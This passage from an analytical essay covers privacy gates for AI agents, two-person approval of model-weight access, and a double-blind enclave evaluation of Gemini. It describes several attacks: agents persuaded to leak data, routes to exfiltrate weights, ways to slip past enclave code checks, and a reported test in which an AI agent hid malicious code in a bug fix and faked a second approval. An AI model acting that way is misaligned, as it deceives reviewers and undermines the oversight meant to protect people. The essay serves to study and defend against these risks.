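Thornton and colleagues suggest that a language model could draft the descriptive parts of each label and an accountable person could approve the list of roles. They leave testing this arrangement to future work, but it fits their results, since the models were much better at tiers than at roles.

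### Judging each flow as it arises

Privacy Conductor controls what an agent receives but does not check what the agent passes on. In the hiring example, the coordinator is allowed to read the background note, so such a gate would release it, and the agent could then email it to the manager. Fixed labels could also cover outgoing messages, but only if someone had foreseen each kind of recipient and purpose. *Say Something Else* (2026) argues that fixed filtering rules alone cannot handle privacy for agents.

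The simplest alternative is to have the agent reason before it writes. When Goel and Gurevych required three models to first name the recipient and the norms for that recipient, leaks on attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the share of outputs that contained all the information needed rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. A separate model that redacted finished messages without being given the task also reduced leaks, but it removed so much that only 22.5% of outputs were still complete. Models seem to judge what to share much better when they are given the message's purpose.

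*Judging Before Propagation* (Wu, Delattre and Cao, 2026) uses a separate model as judge and gives it the whole plan. The paper deals with teams of agents that pass work to one another, where an initially harmless disclosure can do harm later. For example, a scheduling agent may need the time of a medical appointment. Combined with something the agent already knows, the time might reveal a diagnosis, which the agent might pass on to another agent that an attacker controls.

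Their method starts from a graph of the task, showing the agents and the planned hand-offs between them. Before an item leaves the shared memory, the judge considers each hand-off on its route, together with what each recipient has already learned. In slightly simplified notation, an item may travel along a route P only if:

⋀₍ᵤ,ᵥ₎ ∈ P CI(d, u, v, a, ρ | D(v)) = 1

Here d is the person the information is about, u the sender, v the recipient, a the type of information and ρ the transmission principle. D(v) is the record of what v has received so far, and ⋀ means that every hand-off must pass. A strict version of the method withholds the item if any hand-off on the full route fails. A looser version releases the item up to the first hand-off that fails and removes it from messages beyond that point.

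Wu and colleagues tested both versions on 144 invented cases, each with four agents, one or two of them under an attacker's control. They counted each time an item reached a recipient the case's policy ruled out. Without protection, this happened an average of 15.84 times per case. Judging only the first release reduced the average to 10.47, and judging each transfer as it happened reduced it to 6.11. The looser version reduced it to 1.49 and the strict version to 0.62. Looking ahead helps, at least if the plan stays fixed and every message goes through a monitored channel, as the method assumes.

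How much accuracy the agents lose depends on which model is the judge. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, they answered 78% of the test questions correctly under the strict version, compared with 81% with no protection. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, they answered 62% correctly under the strict version.

A language model that reads requests may also be open to persuasion. Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, had one model hold private information while another tried to obtain it. In their baseline runs, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the holder always shared the information with the rightful recipient, and never shared it when the situation gave no reason to and the asker had no relevant role. It did worse when the need was real but the wrong person asked, as might happen if a billing office needed a student's bank details for a refund and a fellow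 student asked for them. Newer models may resist persuasion better, but a gate that ignores the wording of requests avoids this problem.

### Whether the software applies the theory

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue in *Position* that work on language models has applied contextual integrity inadequately. They compared nine earlier studies with four tenets of the theory. Seven described information flows using all five of the theory's parameters. Only one treated privacy as appropriate flow, while the rest measured something else, such as leaks of sensitive data or breaches of the law. None compared flows with genuine privacy norms or assessed whether the norms were legitimate.

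They object that the studies used laws or people's stated preferences as substitutes for norms. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate that person's privacy. Preferences can mislead in the other direction, since people may dislike compulsory disease reporting, which Nissenbaum accepts. None of the nine studies mentioned the three-layer evaluation Nissenbaum uses to decide whether a norm should be kept.

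*Need to Know* (2026), which presents a method for rewriting requests to a remote model, acknowledges that sorting details into essential and non-essential oversimplifies norms that depend on role and purpose. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) adds that many tools based on contextual integrity remove sensitive material from prompts and work poorly when social norms change.

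The criticism also applies to AgentCIScope, which combines law with simulated opinion. Thornton and colleagues have a better defence. They treat the norm as an input, as the 2006 formalisation that Nissenbaum co-wrote did, and call the quality of the policy a separate question. That separation is reasonable as long as somebody assesses the policy before it goes into the gate. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu themselves accept that parts of the framework can be useful for checking compliance, if authors don't claim to have protected privacy in the theory's full sense.

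### Who controls the norm

Fixed labels work badly in situations that nobody planned for. If a nurse covers for a sick colleague, the gate will block access to the colleague's patients until someone updates the assignments. A billing clerk who needs one code from a document that also contains a diagnosis can get only the whole document or nothing. A language model could handle both cases sensibly, but it might also grant access to an intruder who claimed to be covering a shift.

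Fixed labels make mistakes easier to find and correct. The gate returns the rule behind each decision, so an auditor can trace a wrongful release to one label and change it. A model's judgement has no single part an auditor can correct in this way, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu report that models' answers about whether a flow is appropriate can change when the question is paraphrased or the options are reordered.

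*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a checkpoint beside each agent to intercept its messages and other external actions. The checkpoint applies fixed rules to the clear cases and sends the rest for judgement in context. It can allow, redact or refuse an action, or ask the user to approve it. This is probably the most practical of the designs, though much would depend on which cases count as clear.

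| Design | Who writes the norm | Who can change it | Must several parties agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Conductor (Thornton and colleagues) | The Policy Authority | Anyone who can edit the labels or assignments | Only if the authority is a group that requires it |
| Task-graph judge (Wu and colleagues) | Whoever sets the rule for each hand-off, with a model to interpret it | The same people, and whoever chooses the model | No. Every hand-off must pass, but one model judges them all |
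| Checkpoints (Tran and colleagues) | The organisation that runs the agents | Whoever runs its central policy system | No, though some actions may need the user's approval |

When a model writes or interprets the norm, replacing the model can unintentionally change the norm. In the labelling experiment, Anthropic's models wrongly added roles at least twice as often as they wrongly omitted them, while GPT-5.4-mini wrongly omitted roles slightly more often than it added them. A clinic that changed its model supplier could therefore change who sees its records.

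Privacy Conductor avoids this problem if people write the labels, but it assumes that the Policy Authority has good judgement. The guide for the labelling models, for example, mentions only public materials for patients. If a rule kept patients from seeing their own records, a gate would enforce it like any other rule.

A clinic could require both its privacy officer and a patients' representative to approve any change to a list of roles. It would also need some control over which patients are assigned to each doctor, because anyone who could add patients to a doctor's list could give that doctor access to their records without changing a label. Requiring two approvals for every shift change would be too slow, so the clinic might let one manager make temporary assignments and have the patients' representative review them afterwards.

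## Two-person approval for model weights inside AI companies

One of the clinic's two approvers would answer to the clinic and the other to its patients. AI companies use a simpler form of shared control, in which both approvers are employees. Anyone who wants to access a model's weights, or change the code that handles them, needs approval from a second authorised person. Security staff call this two-party or multi-party authorisation. It is a k-of-n threshold with k = 2, applied to permission instead of key shares.

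### One request at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system of two-person approval for model weights. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of safeguards that the company activated in May 2025 with its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic did so because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Some of these safeguards protect the weights, because a thief who ran the model on other machines would escape the company's monitoring.

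Suppose an engineer at Anthropic needs to investigate a fault in a stored copy of a model. The engineer authenticates with a physical security key, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to gain access, and writes a justification. A second person must authorise the request when it comes in, so the engineer can't collect approvals in advance. If that person agrees, the system grants access for a limited period and then withdraws it automatically. Anthropic logs security events centrally and uses software to analyse the logs and raise alerts about suspicious activity. Its plans from October 2024, which are still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), also called for staff to monitor access to the weights manually.

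The time limit matters about as much as the second approval. The 2024 plans aimed to end persistent, high-privilege access to the weights, so that a hacker who took over an engineer's account would usually find that it had no such access and would have to persuade a colleague to grant it.

The approver judges the engineer's stated reason but may not see what the engineer does next. An engineer with a real fault to fix could try to copy the weights while fixing it. Anthropic's main defence is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Weights are very large files, so a slow enough connection would give the security team time to notice. In May 2025 the company called these limits preliminary.

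A dishonest engineer could also try to rewrite the access software to remove the requirement for a second approval. For code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure, Anthropic requires a cryptographic signature on every change and additional reviews on some, and it makes particular teams responsible for the critical parts. It also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

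### What applies in late 2026

Anthropic has since rewritten its safety policy. Version 3.0 took effect in February 2026 and version 3.3 in May. The ASL-3 measures still apply across the company's models, according to thezvi's commentary on the rewrite, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary on ai.rud.is of the company's latest risk report, lists two-party approval for weight access among ten current controls. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which, so an outsider can't tell whether the approval rule has exceptions. It probably had some in 2025, when the company listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as future work.

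Anthropic also narrowed its claims for these controls in May 2025. Until then, the only insiders its policy explicitly excluded from the ASL-3 security standard were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders. The policy defined this group by access, as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them.

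That definition includes the engineer in the example. Two-party approval still makes theft harder for the engineer, but Anthropic's claim to be highly protected against most attackers does not cover the people who use the approval system. The August 2026 report still puts sophisticated insiders out of scope, according to ai.rud.is. Yet thezvi notes that version 3 of the policy recommends that the industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive. This recommendation is good, and it goes well beyond what Anthropic claims to have done.

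### RAND's recommendation

Anthropic discussed two-party control in a 2023 post, but the most detailed public recommendation came from the US research organisation RAND in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including staff of leading AI companies, and described five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker than the last. Level 2 is not designed to stop insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. RAND first recommends multi-party authorisation at level 3, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees.

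At level 3, at least two people must approve any update to sensitive code, and nobody should be able to bypass this by forcing a change through or editing the files directly. To copy the full weights, for instance to a new data centre, staff need approval each time from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. No more than 20 people should be able to make copies.

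If any two of those 20 people could approve a copy, an attacker would have 190 possible pairs to corrupt. Requiring one of the two to be a particular executive reduces this to 19 pairs, but that executive can then hold up every copy by refusing or being away.

For everyday research, RAND would prefer that nobody read the weights directly. One option it suggests is a server where researchers can run any code but can each take out only about a gigabyte a month, with at most 50 or so accounts. Two conspirators would then need more than 40 years to remove a one-terabyte model. RAND advises assuming that a thief needs a tenth of the file or less, since compressed or partial copies may still work well. Two people could remove a tenth in about four years, and all 50 account holders together could do so in two months. Unlike two-person approval, an output cap therefore still gives good protection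 when two approvers collude.

Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND acknowledges that much existing research software, including popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings, needs full access to the weights. Much of the burden of cutting access would fall on the researchers who depend on those tools.

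According to a later RAND report on protecting the ideas behind AI models, most leading developers might already follow the practices at the lower security levels. Since multi-party authorisation starts at level 3 of 5, this is only weak evidence that Anthropic's competitors use it. Anthropic requires outside companies that host its models to have multi-party code review and controls on access approval.

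### Two employees, one management

Two-person approval guards against one dishonest employee, or one whose account a hacker controls. It fails if two authorised employees collude, or if the second person is careless or misled about what the request will do. It does not guard against the company itself, because both approvers answer to the same management. Executives can tell both of them to approve, replace them if they refuse, or have the software changed so that it no longer requires approval.

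RAND's catalogue of attacks includes "organizationally approved access", in which some or all of a company's leaders knowingly cooperate, perhaps for a secret payment. In a related attack, an investor gains influence over a company through a seemingly innocent investment and later uses that influence to force access. Requiring more employees to approve access would not reliably stop either attack.

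Two-person approval still means that an executive who wanted a secret copy of the weights would have to involve people who might refuse or report it. In 2026, Anthropic expanded its channels for reporting breaches of its safety policy. The approval requirement deters secret misconduct better than it deters decisions that management is willing to defend openly.

The rule also applies only to accessing the weights, not to using the model. In April 2026, according to ai.rud.is, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key to several of its models, including the then-restricted Mythos Preview. They did not access any weights, so two-party approval did not apply.

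### Adding an outside approver

A company could give one of the approvals to somebody it does not employ, such as an auditor or a government body.

| Who wants to take the weights | If two employees must agree | If an outsider must agree as well |
|---|---|---|
| One employee | The second employee can refuse | Either of the others can refuse |
| Two authorised employees | Nobody is left to refuse | The outsider can refuse |
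| Senior management | Staff can refuse, but management can replace them | The outsider can refuse, unless management can bypass the system |

The bottom row shows the main reason to involve an outsider, but the most obvious objection is delay. If a model fails at three in the morning, the engineers need an answer in minutes. The company would therefore want an emergency override, which a dishonest management would also use to bypass the outsider. The override could alert the outsider automatically, but someone might already have copied the weights by then.

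Secrecy seems a smaller obstacle than companies might suggest. The justifications would reveal what a company's researchers were working on, and the approver's own computers would become a target for spies, but the approver would not need to see the weights. Anthropic also already trusts some outsiders with confidential material. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received non-public evidence for its review of the company's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, according to ai.rud.is. These outsiders gave advice but had no power to stop anything.

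Liability may be harder to settle. An outsider who approved a theft, or who blocked an urgent repair and left customers without service, could face a large claim. Few organisations would accept that risk unless the company promised to cover their losses, but relying on that promise would make them less independent. An approver who was personally liable might refuse any unusual request.

All three drawbacks would be smaller if the outsider approved only rare and serious actions, such as copying the full weights to a new site, changing the approval software or adding a name to the list of approvers. RAND already wants an executive to consider each full copy separately, so waiting a day for one more signature would do little harm. Two employees could still approve routine repairs.

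Management should not be free to choose a friendly outsider as an approver. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, has had the power to approve the company's choice of external reviewers for its risk reports. A similar arrangement could work for outside approvers. The outside approver would also need a way to check that the company's engineers had not removed the approver's veto in a software update.

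### Whether reviewers can keep up

Two-person approval of code assumes that the second person reads it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied how code review changed at a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, and the number per active developer had risen from 21 to 44 a month.

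The company's number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. People reviewed more changes than before, but a smaller share of the total.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still wrote around three reviews with comments each month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but most probably did not.

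Despite this, the share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They warn that these measures miss many defects and outages, as well as code that becomes hard to maintain. They also warn that the company may have used AI for safer changes.

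The result is fairly reassuring about ordinary mistakes. It may mean that the AI's code was good, or that human review had never caught many of the errors that lead to reversals. It is much weaker evidence on whether approval protects against sabotage. Developers reverse a change when somebody notices a problem, and a saboteur would write a change that nobody notices, so a company could approve a hidden route to its model weights and still have a low reversal rate. The study also covers a firm that sells customer-support software, and an AI developer might review its security code much more strictly.

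Data from AI projects also show a decline in human review, at least for the heaviest users. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the typical rate for AI-written ones was about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. But among "fleet operators", the group with the strongest signs of automation, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. No model weights depend directly on most of this code, so the figures are better evidence about review habits than about weight security.

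Automated review can partly substitute for a second person, and it may well find more ordinary bugs than a tired human would. But it is a poor substitute if the same model writes and reviews the change, because one flaw or hidden instruction could affect both steps. AI agents can also fake a second person's approval. In a UK government test in July 2026, which ai.rud.is describes, an agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for a real open-source project, then used another account it controlled to make the change look approved. Requiring physical security keys held by two known employees would make this much harder, provided the employees don't let their agents use the keys.

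He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review. No change to the code that guards model weights should be exempt. Reviewing every change is practical only if there is little of this code, which is a good reason to follow another of RAND's level 3 rules, that code touching the weights should offer only simple forms of access and rely on as little outside software as possible. Two people can review a small program properly even when AI is writing thousands of changes a month elsewhere in the company.

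## The double-blind evaluation of Gemini

In a double-blind evaluation, the company cannot see the test questions and the evaluator cannot see the model's weights. The evaluator also holds one of the two approvals needed to run any code, unlike the outsiders who examined Anthropic's security. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that it was testing one of its Gemini models this way with outside evaluators. OpenMined's PySyft software handled the approvals. OpenMined had rehearsed the procedure in its 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute.

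### The 2024 rehearsal

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the rehearsal. GPT-2, an old language model that anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, replaced the institute's confidential questions.

Each organisation set up a server to hold its asset and a mock version with the same format but invented contents. The test would run on a third machine, an enclave in Microsoft's cloud with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100, a chip for running AI models. Both organisations had to approve the firewall changes that let the three machines communicate.

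A researcher at either organisation could then write a test program using the mock model and mock questions. If the program worked on those, it should also work on the real ones, so nobody had to reveal a secret to fix a bug. The researcher submitted the program with policies on what went into the computation, what came out and how it ran. Before signing, staff on each side reviewed the code and policies and could check the enclave themselves. A log available to both sides recorded every action.

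After both had signed, the researcher started the run. The two servers sent their assets to the enclave over encrypted channels. The enclave then ran the program, returned the results only to the researcher, and shut down.

Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. The automated steps, including moving the assets and delivering the results, took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so the human steps took about 96% of the time. The total excludes the time each organisation spent getting internal permission to take part. Trask and colleagues (2024) list that time as one of their measures but give no figure for it.

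In the rehearsal, both sides could read all the code, including the code that showed GPT-2's architecture (how its parts fit together). This did no harm because that architecture is public. But AI companies usually regard the architecture of their own models as a trade secret, so a real evaluation would have to protect it.

### Two millionaires and a harder case

In their 2026 report on the Gemini evaluation, Trask and colleagues explain the problem with a classic puzzle. Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer, but neither will reveal their bank balance. One of them launches an enclave with a short open-source program that takes both balances, outputs who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Both read the program, check that the enclave is running it, and send in their balances.

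This works because each millionaire can read every line of the program. In an AI evaluation, the company has to supply its inference code, the program that uses the weights to produce answers, and the evaluator may supply code for scoring them. Either program may contain secrets, so each side must approve code it cannot fully read, running on a machine it may not control. PySyft's procedure addresses the machine first.

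### Checking the machine

One party, the host, launches the enclave and pays for it. The host can switch the enclave off, but the design gives it no other privilege. It must not be able to log in, because an administrator who could log in might wait until the other party had checked the software and then change it. The enclave's operating system therefore has remote login, keyboard, mouse and screen disabled.

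The checks depend on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each processor. The processor derives a private signing key from these numbers, and the manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public key, so anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the processor also creates a separate key to encrypt the enclave's memory, which it destroys when the enclave stops. If the burned-in secrets leaked, or the manufacturer mishandled its certification keys, none of the later checks would be reliable.

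As the enclave starts, it measures its own software. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters even one character. Each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to PySyft. The processor signs the hashes in an attestation report. Measurement protects the approval rule as well as the data. If the host altered PySyft so that one approval counted as two, PySyft's hash would differ from the one the other party expected, and that party would send nothing.

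A hash is only useful to someone who knows which software it belongs to. Developers turn source code into a runnable file in a process called a build, and two builds of the same source often differ in trivial ways, which gives them different hashes. A reproducible build produces an identical file every time, so an evaluator can download the public source, build it and compare the file's hash with the one in the report, or ask an auditor to do so. Not everybody has to check, because one honest person who rebuilds the software and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

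Two further precautions prevent the host from misusing a genuine report. It might show an old one, made before it altered the machine, so each party sends a random number called a nonce and accepts only a report that includes it. The host might also show a report from an honest enclave while directing the data to a different machine. To prevent this, the enclave creates a new pair of keys when it starts and puts the public one in the report. A party that sets up its encrypted connection with that key knows it is connected to the machine that the report describes. In simplified form, the evaluator's side of the check looks like this:

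```
nonce  = random_number()
report = enclave.attest(nonce)

continue only if
    the chip maker's certificates confirm report.signature
    report.nonce    == nonce
    report.hashes   == expected_hashes
    report.firmware >= minimum_version

connection = connect(report.public_key)
connection.send(questions)
```

Each party runs this check for itself and need not rely on the other's verdict.

The lowest layers, such as the processor's microcode, are closed-source, so outsiders cannot rebuild them. Trask and colleagues argue that this adds little risk, because the parties already rely on the chip maker's signature. They also argue that a cloud company cannot give one evaluator a doctored copy, because every user of the hardware gets the same version. Their argument is sound for the cloud company, but it leaves evaluators unprotected against the chip maker.

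### Approving code with hidden passages

Once the machine has passed the check, each side still has to decide whether to approve the other's code. The 2026 design relies on the fact that even a secret program consists of small functions that are not secret. A language model's inference code is mostly a long series of multiplications, additions and similar operations. Open-source libraries such as PyTorch supply these operations, and the company wants to hide only how it combines them.

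The company can therefore black out the sensitive passages and let software check that they call only functions on an agreed allow-list. The functions on the list can calculate, but they cannot open a network connection or write data to a place from which it might leave the enclave. A tool called syft-restrict does the checking. Suppose that the evaluator receives this code:

```
allowed = [matmul, add, multiply, softmax]

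def answer(question):
    x = to_numbers(question)
    for A, B in layers:
        x = [HIDDEN: calls only matmul, add, softmax]
    return to_text(x)
```

In full, the hidden line might be:

```
x = add(x, matmul(softmax(matmul(x, A)), B))
```

Here A and B are tables of weights, matmul multiplies tables of numbers, and softmax turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to one. The evaluator can see that the line uses these operations, but not in what order. Now suppose that the company adds one more hidden line:

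```
save_to_log(question)
```

This function isn't on the list, so the code fails the check. The evaluator learns this without reading the hidden line or relying on the company's description of it. The list must be chosen carefully. For example, it must leave out any function that can run text as code, because such a function could call everything the list is supposed to exclude.

The evaluator can hide parts of its scoring code in the same way, but its list of allowed functions must be stricter. The evaluator receives the result, so a hidden line such as "return A" would give it some of the weights even without a network connection. Trask and colleagues therefore specify that the evaluator's list must also exclude functions that could leak the company's intellectual property. The simplest way to do this is probably to let the hidden scoring code use only the model's answers.

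An allow-list restricts where data can go, but it doesn't show that the hidden calculation uses the company's real model unaltered. A company could hide a few extra multiplications that make its model more cautious, and the list would allow them. It could also upload the weights of a safer model. PySyft's procedure doesn't check that the weights in the enclave are the ones that customers use. An evaluator could send the same harmless questions to the enclave and the public service and compare the answers. This would probably expose a completely different model, but not one altered only for dangerous questions.

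### The Gemini run

Two evaluators used this procedure to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The first was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as a US nonprofit think tank that wants all leading AI developers to be independently audited. AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the AI consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used a private set of prompts designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

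The AILuminate prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Suppliers wrote them under strict non-disclosure terms, and most members of the groups that designed the benchmark never received them. Trask and colleagues cite research which found that leaked test questions inflate scores, and that the effect is greater for larger models.

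AVERI's test followed these steps:

1. **Launch.** The enclave ran on Google Cloud, on a machine with an Intel processor and a single NVIDIA H100. Its software included PySyft, Google's libraries for running Gemini and NVIDIA's attestation tools.
2. **Attestation.** The parties obtained a signed report of the software before they sent in anything secret.
3. **Upload.** Google streamed the model's weights into the enclave, and AVERI sent its encrypted prompts.
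4. **Approval.** PySyft let each side review the code, with any hidden passages blacked out, and waited for both to approve.
5. **Execution.** The enclave put the prompts to Gemini.
6. **Release.** PySyft lets the parties choose whether one or both of them receive the result. In this case AVERI decrypted Gemini's responses, and OpenMined reports that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

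Because the third step comes before the fourth, both secrets are in the enclave before anyone has approved the code that will use them. Until then, their safety depends on PySyft blocking unapproved code, so the parties need to check PySyft's hash before they upload anything.

AVERI's staff judged the responses, whereas specialised AI models normally decide which responses to AILuminate prompts break its guidelines, according to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*. In the 2026 report's general design, the evaluator receives only aggregate scores. AVERI received the full responses, but this did Google little harm, because any customer can collect Flash-Lite's answers. The full responses of an unreleased model would reveal more, and a company might then insist on scoring inside the enclave.

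Trask and colleagues do not report Gemini's scores or how many prompts it received, and Isaac and colleagues give no scores in Google DeepMind's announcement. The two papers are therefore evidence about the procedure, not about whether Gemini is safe. The lack of scores is unfortunate because a total score would not have exposed any prompts.

Secrecy also doesn't prevent selective publication. Trask and colleagues describe a leading AI company that tested 27 private versions of its model on a public leaderboard and published the best result. A company could do the same with 27 double-blind tests if it controlled which results were published. PySyft can guarantee that the evaluator receives the result, but whether the evaluator may publish it depends on their contract.

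OpenMined calls the test the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, "frontier-class" model. That term is generous for Flash-Lite, which came out more than a year before the announcement. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) describes it as a fast, cost-efficient model for high-volume tasks such as translation. But the test used real prompts and weights that were an actual commercial secret, a milestone the 2024 rehearsal had not reached.

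### Where the pilot fell short

The 2026 report describes several gaps between the design and the pilot. The most serious concerns the allow-list, which works only if the inference code consists of functions from open-source libraries. Google's code for Gemini also used proprietary functions, and replacing them would have taken more engineering than the project could manage. AVERI therefore could not inspect all of the code, and syft-restrict could not confine all of it to the list. The project team told AVERI, which accepted the set-up. The report does not mention whether Singapore's institute also accepted it.

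In the earlier example, it is as if the hidden line called a function named "gemini_layer" that only Google could read. The function might only do arithmetic, or it might also record each question, perhaps because an engineer had once added logging for Google's ordinary servers. The rest of the software would then determine whether the record could leave the enclave. Gemini's server communicated through a connection that links programs on the same machine, so it may not have needed network access. The uninspected code would be much less worrying if the enclave denied the server that access, but Trask and colleagues do not say whether it did.

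The enclave's operating system was part of Google's Confidential Space service. Its source code is open, Google publishes the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody without those keys can produce an identical copy. AVERI could compare the enclave's hash with the one Google had published, but could not rebuild the system to confirm that the published version came from the public source.

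In the pilot, Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, so a dishonest Google could in principle have vouched for an altered machine. In the full design, the evaluator checks the chip maker's signature directly, so a cloud company cannot fake a report without the chip maker's help. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot's arrangement required more trust in Google.

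This is probably the easiest gap to close. In the 2024 rehearsal, Microsoft and NVIDIA ran the verification services, and neither was a party to the test. Trask and colleagues pointed out then that anyone the parties trusted could run such a service. A university or a government institute could run the services for future tests while the enclave stayed on Google Cloud. Moving the whole test to another company's cloud would give AVERI more independence, but Google would have to put its weights on a competitor's machines and rely on the enclave to protect them.

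Any one of these gaps would matter less if the others were closed. For example, an independently verified operating system with no route to the network could confine even code that nobody had inspected. In the pilot, AVERI had to rely on Google for the uninspected code, the operating system and the verification. Google was both the cloud company and the owner of the model under test, and it might have been able to break the enclave's guarantees without the chip maker's help. The usual argument for enclaves is that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to do this.

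The host's power to switch off the enclave is a different kind of weakness. The host can prevent a test from finishing, but this exposes nobody's secrets, because the key to the machine's memory disappears when the machine stops. A company that owns the cloud can presumably stop any machine in it, whoever launched the enclave. But a company that cannot see the prompts or the responses would find it hard to tell when a test was going badly. It could more easily refuse to take part in the next test.

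### What each side gained

| | Google | AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| What it kept secret | The weights and some of the inference code | The prompts and Gemini's responses |
| How it could block the test | By refusing approval or stopping the machine | By refusing approval |
| Whom it had to trust | The chip makers and PySyft's developers | The chip makers, PySyft's developers and Google |

Google took little extra risk with its weights. They stayed on Google's own cloud, as they would have if AVERI had sent its prompts through the public service. AVERI could have obtained the weights only through a flaw in the software or hardware, or through test code that got past Google's reviewers. Google also gained a more credible result, because people would find it harder to claim that its model had been trained on the questions.

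AVERI gained better protection for its prompts, though how much better depends on the threat. The most likely threat is an accident, such as an automatic process copying prompts from a log into the next set of training data. The enclave kept the prompts out of Google's ordinary systems, so an engineer with access to those systems could not look them up. Even with some of the code uninspected, this is a real improvement on a promise not to log anything.

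The protection against deliberate cheating by Google was weaker, because Google DeepMind owned the model, Google Cloud ran the machine, and both belong to the same company. Similarly, the two Anthropic employees who must both approve access to the weights answer to the same management. Still, Google had little reason to cheat. Customers pay for Confidential Space because they believe that Google cannot see their data, and the company would have risked that business for a few prompts about an old and inexpensive model. A company might have more reason to cheat if a test decided whether it could release its best model.

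MLCommons also had a stake, since the prompts came from its reserve, but it does not appear among the two parties whose approval PySyft required. AVERI encrypted the prompts, so it presumably had them in readable form. The enclave solved the copy problem between AVERI and Google, but MLCommons still had to trust AVERI not to misuse the prompts. If PySyft had also required MLCommons's approval, MLCommons could have vetoed particular tests, but it could not have stopped AVERI from misusing its copy.

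For tests that consist only of prompts and answers, the main benefit is thus protecting the prompts. The method could be more valuable for tests that examine a model's internal workings, in which evaluators need to read the numbers that the model calculates on the way to an answer, or alter them to see how its behaviour changes. According to Trask and colleagues, companies currently tend to give such access only to people with close ties to them, such as evaluators they employ. An outsider could instead submit the test's code to an enclave and receive only the findings. The company's reviewers would have a harder job, because code that can read a model's internal calculations could leak the model's secrets in many more ways.

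### Why people are the bottleneck

Trask and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to double-blind evaluation is now the human work of legal agreements and code review, rather than the computing performance lost by running a model in an enclave. They put that loss below 5%, citing NVIDIA, which makes the chips.

The 2024 timings seem to support this, but they are weaker evidence than they look because five rows of data and a tiny model required little computation. With thousands of prompts and a large model, the run might take hours, while the review might take no longer than before, because reviewers read the program and not the prompts. The 2026 report gives no timings for the Gemini test. The biggest compromise in that test had a technical cause, since the team lacked the engineering capacity to rewrite Gemini's code in open-source functions. Engineering therefore still seems to be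 a bottleneck for evaluators who want the full guarantee.

The conclusion is more convincing as an explanation of why such tests are rare. Before a company uploads its weights, its lawyers have to decide who would be liable for a leak, and its security staff have to study an unfamiliar system. The evaluator has to do much the same. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a case study by a designer who worked on OpenMined's software, reaches a similar view from interviews and workshops between 2021 and 2023 with AI companies, NGOs, policy advisers and academics. Even when the enclave's protections worked, collaborations struggled because people were unsure how the system would enforce their policies and found its security guarantees hard to interpret. The designer's prototypes included a page where the parties could discuss a proposed computation and vote on it, and a simplified view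 for people who don't read code. The study does not give the number of interviews, and a designer may be more likely than an engineer to notice such problems. However, participants in the 2024 rehearsal also asked for simpler explanations.

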